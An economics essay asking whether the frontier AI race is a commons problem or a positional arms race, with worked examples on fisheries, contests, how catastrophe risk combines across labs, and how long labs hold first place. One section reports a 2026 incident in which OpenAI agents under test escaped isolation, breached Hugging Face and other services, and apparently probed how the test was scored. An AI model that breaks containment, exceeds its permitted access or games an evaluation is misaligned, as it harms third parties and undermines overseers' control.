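# Is the frontier AI race a commons problem or a positional arms race?

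## What is the difference between a commons problem and a positional arms race?

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They compete for customers, capital and researchers, and each wants to have the most capable model first. Governments also compete, especially those of the United States and China, because the same models can be used for business, intelligence work and war. Many observers, including people who work at the labs, think the race is going faster than is good for the public, and perhaps for the competitors themselves.

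Economics has two standard explanations for that kind of excess. In a commons problem, several parties overuse something they all depend on, because each keeps the gain from its own use and bears only part of the damage. In a positional arms race, rivals whose rewards depend on who is ahead keep spending to get ahead, and each one's spending offsets the others'. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines elements of both in one model. The labs compete for commercial leadership, and they share the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all of them, whoever caused it. The two explanations call for different remedies, so it matters how much of the excess each accounts for.

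An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a party does not take into account when it acts. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In both worked examples below, the parties are in an equilibrium that each would gladly leave if the others left too.

### Pastures and fisheries

The popular version of the commons problem comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal gets all the proceeds of its sale, which Hardin writes as nearly +1. The overgrazing it causes is a loss of −1 shared among all the herdsmen, so the owner bears only a fraction of it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin noted that pollution works the same way in reverse, because people put something harmful into a shared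 place and each suffers only part of the result. This reversed version fits a risk of catastrophe more closely.

Economists had worked out the mechanism earlier and more precisely. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, set out to explain why the sea's resources yield no rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of working them. Gordon had surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the number of fishermen and traps had risen for years but the catch had not. Gordon's explanation is that nobody owns a fish until it is caught. A newcomer joins if the average boat's earnings cover the cost of fishing, even though one more boat may add very little to the total catch and mostly takes fish that others would have caught. Boats keep arriving until the surplus is gone. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy", Gordon wrote, as quoted in Karpoff (2021),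 *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*.

Karpoff objects that Hardin made the commons problem look like a matter of too many people on too little land. On Gordon's account, two boats are enough to cause it. A fishery can also lose its value while fish are still plentiful, because the waste is in the surplus boats and fuel.

In a simple example, three fishermen share a bay. One of them puts in x units of effort, and all three together put in X. Each unit earns its owner 12 − X after costs, so a unit earns less the more they fish in total. A fisherman who puts in x therefore earns x(12 − X). If the other two put in 3 units each, the third earns x(6 − x), which is 8 when x is 2, 9 when x is 3, and 8 when x is 4. His best choice is 3. The same is true for the other two, so the equilibrium is 3 units each, and each fisherman earns 9.

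If they all put in 2 instead, each would earn 2 × 6 = 12. But any one of them could then raise effort to 3 and earn 15, while the other two would drop from 12 to 10. The one who moves gains 3 and the others lose 4 between them, which is the externality. Together the three earn X(12 − X), which peaks at 36 when total effort is 6 and falls to 27 at the equilibrium total of 9. Adding users lowers their combined earnings further. With five, each puts in 2 and earns 4, and with eleven, each puts in 1 and earns 1. As the number of users grows without limit, total effort approaches 12 and the return per unit of effort approaches zero, which is Gordon's result.

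All this assumes that the bay has no rules. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying what happens when there are rules. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a National Research Council survey she helped edit, distinguishes a resource from the rules people make for it. A resource is common-pool if it is difficult to keep users out and one person's use leaves less for others. Open access is the case in which no rules limit who may use the resource or how much they may take. A state, a private owner or a community of users can also govern the same resource.

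Hardin confused shared property with open access, according to critics whose work Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) review, and the historical record supports them. Villages in the Swiss Alps shared property for centuries without ruining it. Governments that nationalised forests, pastures and inshore fisheries to save them often did damage. They outlawed the local rules but lacked the staff to enforce their own, and so created the open access they had set out to prevent. Three fishermen who share a commons can avoid a commons problem if they can agree on 2 units each and can see one another's boats.

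### Suits, houses and arms

The other explanation, a positional arms race, starts with goods that people value by comparison. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976, and Robert Frank built the theory of overspending on it. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) gives the example of a job interview, where a good suit is one that looks good next to the other candidates' suits. If some candidates wear more expensive suits, the rest make a worse impression in the suits they already own, an effect called a positional externality. The sensible response is to match the spending, but once everyone has done so, each candidate has the same chance of getting the job as at the start.

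Such spending becomes an arms race when it escalates. The chapter *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* defines a positional arms race as an escalating pattern of mutually offsetting investments by rivals whose rewards depend on relative performance. Its examples include advertising wars, anabolic steroids and cram courses for college entrance tests.

But caring about rank is not enough to produce overspending. Rank must also matter more for some goods than for others, a part of the theory people often leave out. Frank illustrates this with two choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Because standing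 matters more for houses than for holidays, people work too much and spend too much on housing.

Frank then applies the same reasoning to armaments. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but one with fewer weapons may lose its independence. Both countries therefore shift money from consumption to weapons, and neither ends up safer. If relative position mattered equally for consumption and weapons, there would be no arms race, because the pain of being behind in consumption would exactly offset the appeal of being ahead in weapons.

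Suppose each country attaches an extra weight α to being ahead in arms and an extra weight β to being ahead in consumption, on top of what arms and consumption are worth to it in themselves. When it considers moving a dollar from consumption to arms, it multiplies the value of the added arms by (1 + α) and the value of the lost consumption by (1 + β). Two identical countries that reason this way never get ahead of each other, so the best split of their budgets is the one they would choose if both weights were zero. They choose that split when α equals β, because the two factors cancel, and they overspend on arms when α is larger.

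Applying this condition to a frontier lab requires knowing how the lab would otherwise have used its money and researchers' time. Suppose the alternative is safety testing. If customers and investors compared labs on safety as keenly as on capability, labs would have no positional reason to favour capability, however fierce their rivalry. Calling the AI race positional therefore means claiming that labs benefit from being ahead in capability, and that they benefit more from this than from being ahead in whatever they give up for it.

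Economists usually model such rivalry as a contest, in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a fixed prize. Suppose three rivals compete for $90, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the other two spend $20 each, a rival who spends $10 has a one-in-five chance, worth $18, and nets $8. Spending $20 raises the chance to one in three, worth $30, and nets $10. Spending $30 nets about $8.60. The best reply to $20 is therefore $20, and in equilibrium each rival spends that much and nets $10. If all three had spent $10, each would still have had a one-in-three chance but would have netted $20. This is an extreme form of Frank's condition, because spending on the contest matters only relative to what rivals spend, while money saved keeps its full value however much they save.

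Together the three burn 60 of the 90 they are fighting over. With nine rivals the figure is 80.

### Why people mix them up

The confusion between commons problems and arms races goes back to Hardin's founding essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons". It opens with the nuclear arms race, citing two scientists who saw both sides facing "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", before turning to the pasture. Hardin linked the two because, as he correctly saw, neither had a technical fix. They also look alike from the outside.

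One such sign is that the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. The fishery fits if each fisherman must choose between 2 and 3 units of effort. Choosing 3 earns him 15 rather than 12 if the other two hold back, 12 rather than 10 if only one does, and 9 rather than 8 if neither does. The contest also fits if each contestant must choose between spending 10 and spending 20. In the same three cases, spending 20 nets 25 rather than 20, 16 rather than 12.5, and 10 rather than 8.

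Lone restraint here means that one racer slows down while the others remain free to choose their speed. The one who slows down loses in a commons as well as in a positional race, as a fisherman does when he cuts back alone. So the fact that a lab loses its place by stopping alone doesn't show that the AI race is about place, although people cite it as evidence.

| | Fishery | Contest |
|---|---|---|
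| All three at the equilibrium | 9 each | 10 each |
| All three hold back | 12 each | 20 each |
| One holds back alone | 8; the others earn 12 each | 8; the others net 16 each |
| One races while the others hold back | 15; the others earn 10 each | 25; the others net 12.5 each |

The two problems resemble each other because their payoffs have the same mathematical form. A fisherman earns his own effort times (12 − X), where X is everyone's total effort, and a contestant's net winnings are her own effort times (90/X − 1). In both cases, each person collects an average return per unit of effort, which falls as total effort rises, and ignores how much their own effort lowers everyone else's return. Karpoff treats the commons problem as one of a wider family of problems in which people spend resources to capture value because nobody has a secure right to it.

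The two examples differ in how joint income changes with total effort. The fishermen's joint income rises until total effort reaches 6, then falls. The contestants' joint income is 90 − X, which falls from the first unit of effort. Up to a point, fishing brings in fish that nobody would otherwise have, while effort in the contest only decides who gets the 90.

### Questions that do separate them

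One test is to imagine that nothing could go wrong and ask whether a rival's advance would still hurt. The contest involves no danger, yet if one rival raises its spending from 20 to 30, each of the others sees its net winnings fall from 10 to about 5.7. In the fishery, the counterpart of danger is depletion. If the fish were inexhaustible, so that a unit of effort earned the same however many boats were out, a neighbour could fish day and night without harming anyone. For AI, the test is whether a lab would still mind a rival's better model if everyone knew that all models were safe. If it would, that points towards a contest for standing, but not conclusively, because a rival can also hurt the lab by bidding up the price of chips and electricity, which is a matter of scarcity.

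Now suppose the danger remains but the prize is split equally among all the racers, whatever order they arrive in. The test is whether each still goes faster than the group wants. The three contestants stop spending, because each gets 30 regardless. The fishermen stay at 3 units each, because they never had a prize for arriving first. For this test, the racers must share only the reward for rank. If the fishermen pooled their entire net income, each would receive a third of X(12 − X) and want the total X that makes it largest, so they would stop overfishing too, but for a different reason.

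The two cases also differ in what the racers would choose if they could decide together and hold one another to it. The fishermen would reduce their fishing to a total of 6, but they would not stop. The contestants would spend nothing and draw lots for the prize. Even halving their spending again, from 10 each to 5, would leave each of them with 25 instead of 20. If AI development were like the fishery, there would be a right speed somewhere below the present one, and much of the work would be finding it. If it were like the contest, the racers would gain from every bit of slowing until the race stopped.

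No serious account treats AI as a purely positional contest, because the research produces things people use. The racers' best joint level of effort is zero only in a model where effort creates nothing, and real rivalries combine competition for position with useful output. That model also considers only the racers' interests. Customers who get better AI models sooner may want the speed that the labs would jointly give up.

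The answers can also be mixed. A lab might fear falling behind and also add to a danger that would mostly harm others. A rival's advance would then hurt the lab even in a safe world, and equal sharing would still leave everyone going too fast.

### What the word "commons" has covered in work on AI

Writers on AI have applied Hardin's vocabulary to many problems that pass none of these checks. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) study why ethics guidelines for AI research have so little effect. They model 100 researchers, split into groups. Each researcher starts with an endowment and either follows a norm, at some cost, or ignores it. If too few members of a group comply, everyone in the group risks losing part of their endowment; otherwise, everyone keeps it. Over time, researchers tend to copy strategies that earn more. They find that compliance is most common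 when following the norm takes little from the researcher, when groups are small, and when people think failure is likely and would cause large losses.

Suppose each researcher has an endowment of 1, complying costs 0.01, and the expected loss is one half if the group falls short. A researcher who complies ends up with 0.99 if the group succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while one who doesn't comply ends up with 1.00 or 0.50. The model describes a public good with a threshold, like a bridge that gets built only if enough people chip in. It isn't a commons, because the payoffs contain no stock that use wears down, and a second violation in a group that has already failed does no further harm. It isn't a positional arms race either, because a violator saves 0.01 whether or not the neighbours comply and gains nothing from being ahead of them. It isn't even always a prisoner's dilemma, since a researcher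 whose compliance tips the group over the threshold ends up with 0.99 instead of 0.50. The results on group size are sound for the problem of getting people to sign up to norms, but they bear little on how fast labs should go.

A broader net comes from Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which gathers many failures of cooperation under the name "structural tragedies". A situation qualifies if it meets five conditions:

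- several actors decide independently;
- each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking the advantage harms the others;
- seeking the advantage pays better whatever the others do;
- everyone would prefer universal restraint to a free-for-all;
- enforcement is hard.

Dasdan ticks all five for overgrazed pastures, arms build-ups between states, bank runs, antibiotic resistance, climate change and AI governance, and also for hockey players who skate without helmets, an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A player without a helmet sees a little better than opponents who wear one, but when everyone goes without, the advantage cancels and the injuries remain. This case is almost purely positional, yet it gets the same five ticks as the pasture. Bank runs arguably do not belong on the list. A depositor who is confident that everyone else will leave their money in has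 no reason to withdraw, so withdrawing is not always the better choice. That makes a run closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the others to hold back too.

The AI case is the most instructive because Dasdan argues for different conditions on different grounds. The argument that acceleration beats restraint is about relative standing. A lab takes a decisive lead if it speeds up while others wait, and becomes obsolete if it waits while others speed up. OpenAI's changes of legal form, made to raise more capital, illustrate this. But to show that even a likely winner would prefer universal restraint, Dasdan relies mainly on a shared hazard, a catastrophe that would strike winners and losers alike.

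Dasdan also considers actors who do not take catastrophe seriously. For them, the race is still wasteful because it involves duplicated research, bidding wars for talent and hardware that the next clever algorithm may devalue. Dasdan's severity index falls from about 4,000 to about 1,000 in this case, but the ratio carries little weight because the index rests on Dasdan's own scoring. The concession that the race would stay wasteful without the danger matters more, since a pure commons problem would disappear if the danger did.

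Dasdan wants to predict when voluntary restraint will break down, and lumping the cases together does no harm for that purpose. Five ticks do mean that restraint is in trouble, but they don't show whether the racers should want a total of 6 or 0.

### One payoff for both

Since a lab may face both forces, it helps to have a payoff with room for each of them. Let x be one racer's speed and X the speed of all racers together. Then

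payoff = b(x) + P × p − D

The own-capability term, b(x), is the value to the racer of its own progress, regardless of where anyone else stands, minus the cost of that progress. The relative-standing term is P × p, where P is the prize for leading and p is the racer's chance of winning the prize, or its share of it. The value of p rises with the racer's own speed and falls with its rivals' speed. The shared-hazard term, D, is the part of the expected damage from total speed X that falls on this racer.

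The two worked examples are special cases. In the fishery, b(x) = 12x, there is no prize, and D = xX. This hazard is milder than the one people fear from AI because it falls on each user in proportion to use. In the contest, b(x) is the cost, −x, the prize P is 90, the chance p is x/X, and D is zero. Removing the danger sets D to zero, and sharing the prize equally among three racers fixes p at one third.

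Adding up all the racers' payoffs shows where excess speed comes from. Their chances of winning sum to one at any speed, so the prize contributes P to the total however fast they go, and a group deciding together would ignore it. A single racer does not ignore it, because going a little faster raises its own p. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of P and on how strongly the chance of winning responds to a head start, called the contest sensitivity here. The group also counts every racer's damage, D, while a single racer counts only its own. Gan calls the resulting gap the hazard externality, since each lab gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. The own-capability term creates no gap, so if it were the only term, each racer would choose the speed that the group wanted.

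Adding the terms is a simplification, because a catastrophe bad enough to matter here would also destroy the prize. P × p is therefore worth something only if the catastrophe does not happen. A larger prize gives a racer more reason to hurry but also more to lose.

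## What do the racers share, and does racing use it up?

Fishermen share a stock of fish, but it is less obvious what frontier labs share. Three plausible candidates are the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, public and political tolerance of AI, and the supply of chips and electricity. For each, it helps to ask whether one lab's use leaves less for the others, and whether anyone can keep a lab out.

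### Chips and power

Chips are the easiest candidate to rule out. One lab's use does leave less for the rest, but Gordon's fishermen could take fish without paying anyone, while a lab has to buy or rent chips from an owner, who can refuse and who charges more as demand rises.

Suppose one lab's extra orders raise the price of a chip by $1,000 while the other labs are buying 100,000 chips between them. The other labs pay $100 million more, and the chip makers receive it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm that occurs through prices and gives someone else a matching gain. A surplus fishing boat, by contrast, burns fuel without giving anyone a matching gain.

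Some of the costs of computing are not reflected in its price. A utility may spread the cost of new power lines over all its customers, or a generator built for a data centre may pollute the local air. These are externalities, but they fall mainly on households and neighbours rather than on rival labs. A lab might also buy chips partly to keep them from a competitor, which is a move in a contest for position. Gan leaves all of this out by giving each lab its own computing capacity, so that a new lab doesn't take any from the others.

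### Why catastrophe risk resembles dirty air

No lab can be excluded from the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe or escape the harm if one happens. Each risk a lab takes lowers everyone's chance of avoiding one. In these two respects, the race resembles a fishery.

The resemblance to a fishery is weaker when it comes to losses. A fisherman keeps the fish that the others lose, but a lab doesn't gain the safety it takes away from everyone else. The danger is a by-product of its research. The loss to each victim also doesn't shrink when there are more victims. If ten boats miss out on a ton of fish, each loses 100 kilos on average, but a catastrophe that would ruin three labs would ruin all four if there were a fourth. Economists call this kind of harm a public bad, meaning that nobody can escape it and one person's exposure doesn't reduce anyone else's. The usual example is air pollution, which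 Hardin described as a commons problem in reverse.

As overfishing reduces catches, fishing pays less and less, which warns fishermen and eventually discourages them from overfishing. AI labs may get no such warning, because the danger from one lab doesn't make another lab's research slower or less profitable until a catastrophe happens.

A government could create a limited supply of risk for labs to share, more like a fish stock, by capping the total it will accept. Under a cap of 10 percentage points, a lab that used 4 would leave 6 for the other labs.

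### Three ways for danger to add up

How much one lab's restraint helps depends on how the risks from all the labs combine. In a hypothetical race between three labs, the safeguards of the lab with the most advanced model have a 4 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance is 2 percent for the second lab and 6 percent for the last, which has the weakest model.

If a failure at any lab is enough for a catastrophe, and failures at different labs are unrelated, the danger is roughly the sum of the labs' risks, 12 percent. (The exact figure is 11.6 percent, because the sum double-counts years in which two labs fail.) If only the most advanced model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger is the leader's 4 percent.

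The remaining possibility is that all three labs face the same threat. For instance, a criminal group that wants a model's help with a weapon might try every lab in turn, and it needs only one lab's safeguards to fail. If anything that gets past good safeguards also gets past worse ones, the lab with the worst safeguards fails whenever any lab does, so the danger is 6 percent. Economists call this the weakest-link form because the least careful developer decides the outcome.

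| Chance of catastrophe, percent | Now | Leader halves its failure rate | Middle lab halves its rate | Last lab halves its rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all labs | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Most advanced model alone | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Least careful developer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If total risk is the sum of the labs' risks, restraint by any lab reduces it in proportion to the danger that lab adds. If total risk depends only on the weakest link, the leader's caution doesn't reduce it, and improvement by the least safe lab stops helping once that lab is safer than the next-worst one. This is why the bottom right figure is 4 and not 3.

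When only the most advanced model matters, the leading lab is the one to restrain, but which lab leads can change. If the leader stops and the last-place lab, which has poor safeguards, overtakes it, the danger rises from 4 percent to 6 percent. A rule here can exempt labs that are far behind, but it has to cover any lab close enough to take the lead.

Gan adds the labs' hazards together. In the main version, each of N labs contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a fourth lab working at the same speed as the others adds no danger. Gan also tries a version in which each lab's hazard stays the same as others join, so a fourth lab raises the total hazard by a third at any given speed. The second version seems closer to what people fear from a crowded field.

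Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume instead that danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved beyond what safety work can handle, so the follower adds no danger until it takes the lead. Similarly, in an older model called "Racing to the Precipice", which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses, only the winner builds the dangerous technology, and its own level of safety determines the chance of disaster. None of these models takes the weakest-link form, which is arguably the natural one for theft and misuse, so their results on who should slow down don't carry over to those dangers.

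### When the loser's safety counts too

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied cases between the winner-only case and the sum. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Higher performance raises a state's chance of winning, and each state decides how much performance to give up for safety. A disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser's payoff from a safe win is between 0 and 1, and it is lower when the states are more hostile to each other ("enmity" in the model).

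Emery-Xu and his co-authors first assume that only the winner's safety affects the risk. They then give the loser's safety a weight of up to one half and reduce the winner's weight to match. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety counts for more. This holds whether the states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither, though the evidence for the full-knowledge case comes from simulations.

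Disaster risk can be much higher when it depends on both states' safety instead of only the winner's. In one case, neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.44, and the better performer is certain to win. Their formula then gives a disaster risk of 20 percent if only the winner's safety counts and 56 percent if both states' safety counts equally.

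The increase comes from how the states behave, since the two weights always add up to one and counting the loser's safety therefore doesn't add a second source of danger. When each state's safety has half the weight, a state that gives up some performance for safety reduces its chance of winning by just as much as before but gets only half the protection. This fully explains the 20-to-56 example, because both states choose the same level of safety. When states know their capabilities, danger also rises because the loser is more likely to be the weaker state, which sacrifices more safety to keep up, and the loser's safety now affects the outcome.

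This is the logic of pollution, but it applies only when the states are rivals. In the model, if neither state cares which of them wins, both choose full safety, whatever the weights. Fishermen, by contrast, overfish even when they don't care who catches the most. The result also concerns how careful each state is, rather than how fast it moves, and each state makes only one decision.

A loser may be able to choose whether it affects safety at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models competing states, and examines when they deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In this model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back a risky technology unless it catches up. Most of the danger in such a race would come from the leader.

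### Public tolerance and the July 2026 break-in

Of the things the labs might share, tolerance of AI is the most like a stock of fish. Accidents can deplete it, years without accidents can restore it, and every lab depends on it for customers, permits and light regulation. But it is a commons only if people blame AI in general for an accident. If they blame the company responsible, the harm is to that company's own reputation. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about whom people blame.

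OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

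The most direct harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not in the frontier race. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. OpenAI's agents had also breached four other services, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Hugging Face later asked OpenAI for $100 million for its community's cyber defence, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared.

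OpenAI has been harmed as well. Fortune describes an investigation costing millions and a threat to the price of the company's planned share listing. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the company a "public nuisance" and asking a court to make it change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. OpenAI was in effect arguing that the blame belonged to the whole industry. But part of the case is specific to OpenAI. The complaint alleges that company officials told Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

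Other labs look most exposed on regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported that within days the break-in had brought renewed calls for rules on AI in general. In September Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to safety controls and audits. Gan, who describes the accord, doesn't attribute it to the incident, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that the break-in placed this burden on the other five companies.

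The evidence on trust is thinner. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to a Chinese model it could run itself. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* links the resulting frustration with OpenAI and Anthropic to a new Nvidia-led alliance of more than 40 organisations for open security tools. So Anthropic may have lost some goodwill, but because of its own safeguards rather than OpenAI's agents.

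Public reactions mostly treated the episode as a shared problem rather than a chance for rivals to win customers. AI executives pressed OpenAI to disclose more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development (quoted in Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

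People protecting a shared reputation might respond that way, but Amodei gave a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the economic damage minimal and worries that more capable agents, no better aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He also mentions similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. If that is right, danger comes from several labs at once, which favours a model that sums the danger across labs over one in which only the leader matters.

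Tolerance therefore looks like only a partial commons. The lawsuit and the threat to the share price fell on OpenAI, while pressure for regulation spread more widely. The more precisely courts and investors can assign blame, the less one lab's carelessness uses up the tolerance that the others depend on.

### Would a single lab be any safer for everyone else?

Catastrophe risk is therefore the main thing the racers share. One objection is that most of the people a catastrophe would hurt do not work for or own a frontier lab. The risk to them is like ordinary pollution, which one factory can cause without any competitors, and it would remain if there were only one frontier lab.

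Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost each of three labs $1 trillion and everyone else a combined $97 trillion. Each added percentage point of risk then has an expected cost of $1 trillion. The lab that adds it counts its own $10 billion and ignores the other $990 billion. Only $20 billion of that falls on the other two labs, so the commons problem among the labs is about 2 percent of the cost ignored. If the three merged, the new company would count $30 billion and still ignore $970 billion.

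One reply is that a developer may be more exposed to the danger than such figures suggest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the racers to cities pulling wooden horses through their own gates, each unsure whether its horse holds treasure or enemy agents. A city that guesses wrong is the first to suffer. But a developer that expects to be ruined still counts only its own ruin. If each lab stood to lose $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, it would count $100 billion out of $1.27 trillion, or about 8 percent.

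The objection is right about the size of the problem, and it limits what the economic models can show. Gan leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider damage. Their results therefore describe how much faster the labs go than is best for the labs themselves. An agreement among the fishermen in the bay would solve their whole problem because nobody else depended on the fish, but three labs that made the same kind of agreement would choose the speed that was best for the three of them and still leave out $970 billion of the cost.

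## How much does it pay a lab to be first?

Even if every AI model were perfectly safe, a frontier lab would still have commercial reasons to hurry. A better model earns more even if rivals don't improve theirs, because customers find more work for it to do. It also attracts customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, which economists call business stealing. And if AI can speed up AI research, a lab that gets ahead might use its own models to stay ahead permanently. Business stealing and the hope of a lasting lead are positional, so they belong to the term P × p in the payoff. The profit from a better model that isn't taken from rivals belongs to b(x), and gives a lab no reason to go faster than the labs as a group would like.

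Suppose a new model adds $10 billion a year to a lab's profit. About $6 billion of that comes from work that customers used to do without AI. The other $4 billion is positional, meaning that it comes from rivals, who lose the same amount. The lab would pay up to $10 billion a year for the model, but the labs together gain only $6 billion, so any cost above that leaves them worse off as a group. Company accounts don't separate the two amounts, but rankings, customer data and prices give some idea of how large the positional part is.

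### How long first place lasts

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Going by its scores and the models' release dates, Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, lost it on 11 December, regained it on 19 February 2026 and lost it again on 5 March. Those leads lasted 23, 70 and 14 days, and some were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In December OpenAI's best model scored less than a point higher than Google's, and each score had a margin of error of several points.

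Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a similar ranking called the Intelligence Index. Anthropic took the lead on that index in February with Claude Opus 4.6, and Google passed Anthropic by four points about two weeks later, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Anthropic was never first on Epoch's index that winter.

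Anthropic then held first place for longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored nearly five points higher than any other lab's best model. Anthropic models also came first in Artificial Analysis's July, August, September and late October rankings. Anthropic kept the lead by replacing its own top model, first with Opus 5 and later with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI was often close behind. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was two points behind the leader in August.

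First place changed hands again on 28 October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The day before, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Google followed Carbon on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher and cost about 17 percent less per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

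At the start of September, Google's best model ranked tenth. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was mocking the company with "gemini who?" Eight weeks later Google was first. Trailing for a few months apparently does a lab little lasting harm, at least if it has Google's money and chips. This suggests that holding first place in any given month is worth little.

### How quickly others catch up

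Labs with far less money also stay fairly close to the leaders. Many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months by October 2026. On the Intelligence Index, the gap widened from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October. Part of that increase may be due to the new version's greater use of private tests, which are harder to prepare for.

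Ordinary users notice less of a gap. On Arena, people vote between answers from two unnamed models. Google led in the week to 15 November, with the best Chinese models about 40 points behind, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A 40-point gap means people prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give two reasons why followers can keep up. The cost of training a model to a given level has been halving about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $250 million in 16 months. Each further improvement also takes disproportionately more computing, so a follower that spends much less ends up only a little behind. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek published a better one trained for just over $5 million, although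 that figure leaves out the research that made the saving possible. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a lab that spends heavily to get ahead will have only a short time to charge monopoly prices.

Followers can also learn directly from the leader through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This gives them some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the queries. Epoch's four-month lag reflects every way of catching up, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributes. A leader can protect itself by keeping its best model private, but then it can't sell access to that model.

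Imitation makes first place worth less, but it also reduces the profit that seemed independent of rivals. As Goldstein and Salib point out, a lab can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. A lab therefore has to keep improving to keep its profits, even if it doesn't care about beating other frontier labs. The widening gap since late 2025 gives the leading labs a little more time to earn back the cost of each advance, which slightly raises the reward for being among them.

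### Whether customers follow the leader

Leads of a few weeks could still be worth competing for if customers switched labs every time the lead changed. Some of the best data on this comes from Ramp, which provides cards and bill-payment software to American businesses. In May 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers, 41 percent to 39 (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). By October 44.8 percent were paying Anthropic and 40.6 percent OpenAI (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). Anthropic was first on the Intelligence Index for most of that period and gained about four points, but OpenAI gained as well.

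Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6 percent, or half of the AI buyers, must have been paying both. Such a business can switch by sending more of its work to a supplier it already has. Easy switching increases the reward for having the better model this month, but a lab can lose that work again when the next model comes out.

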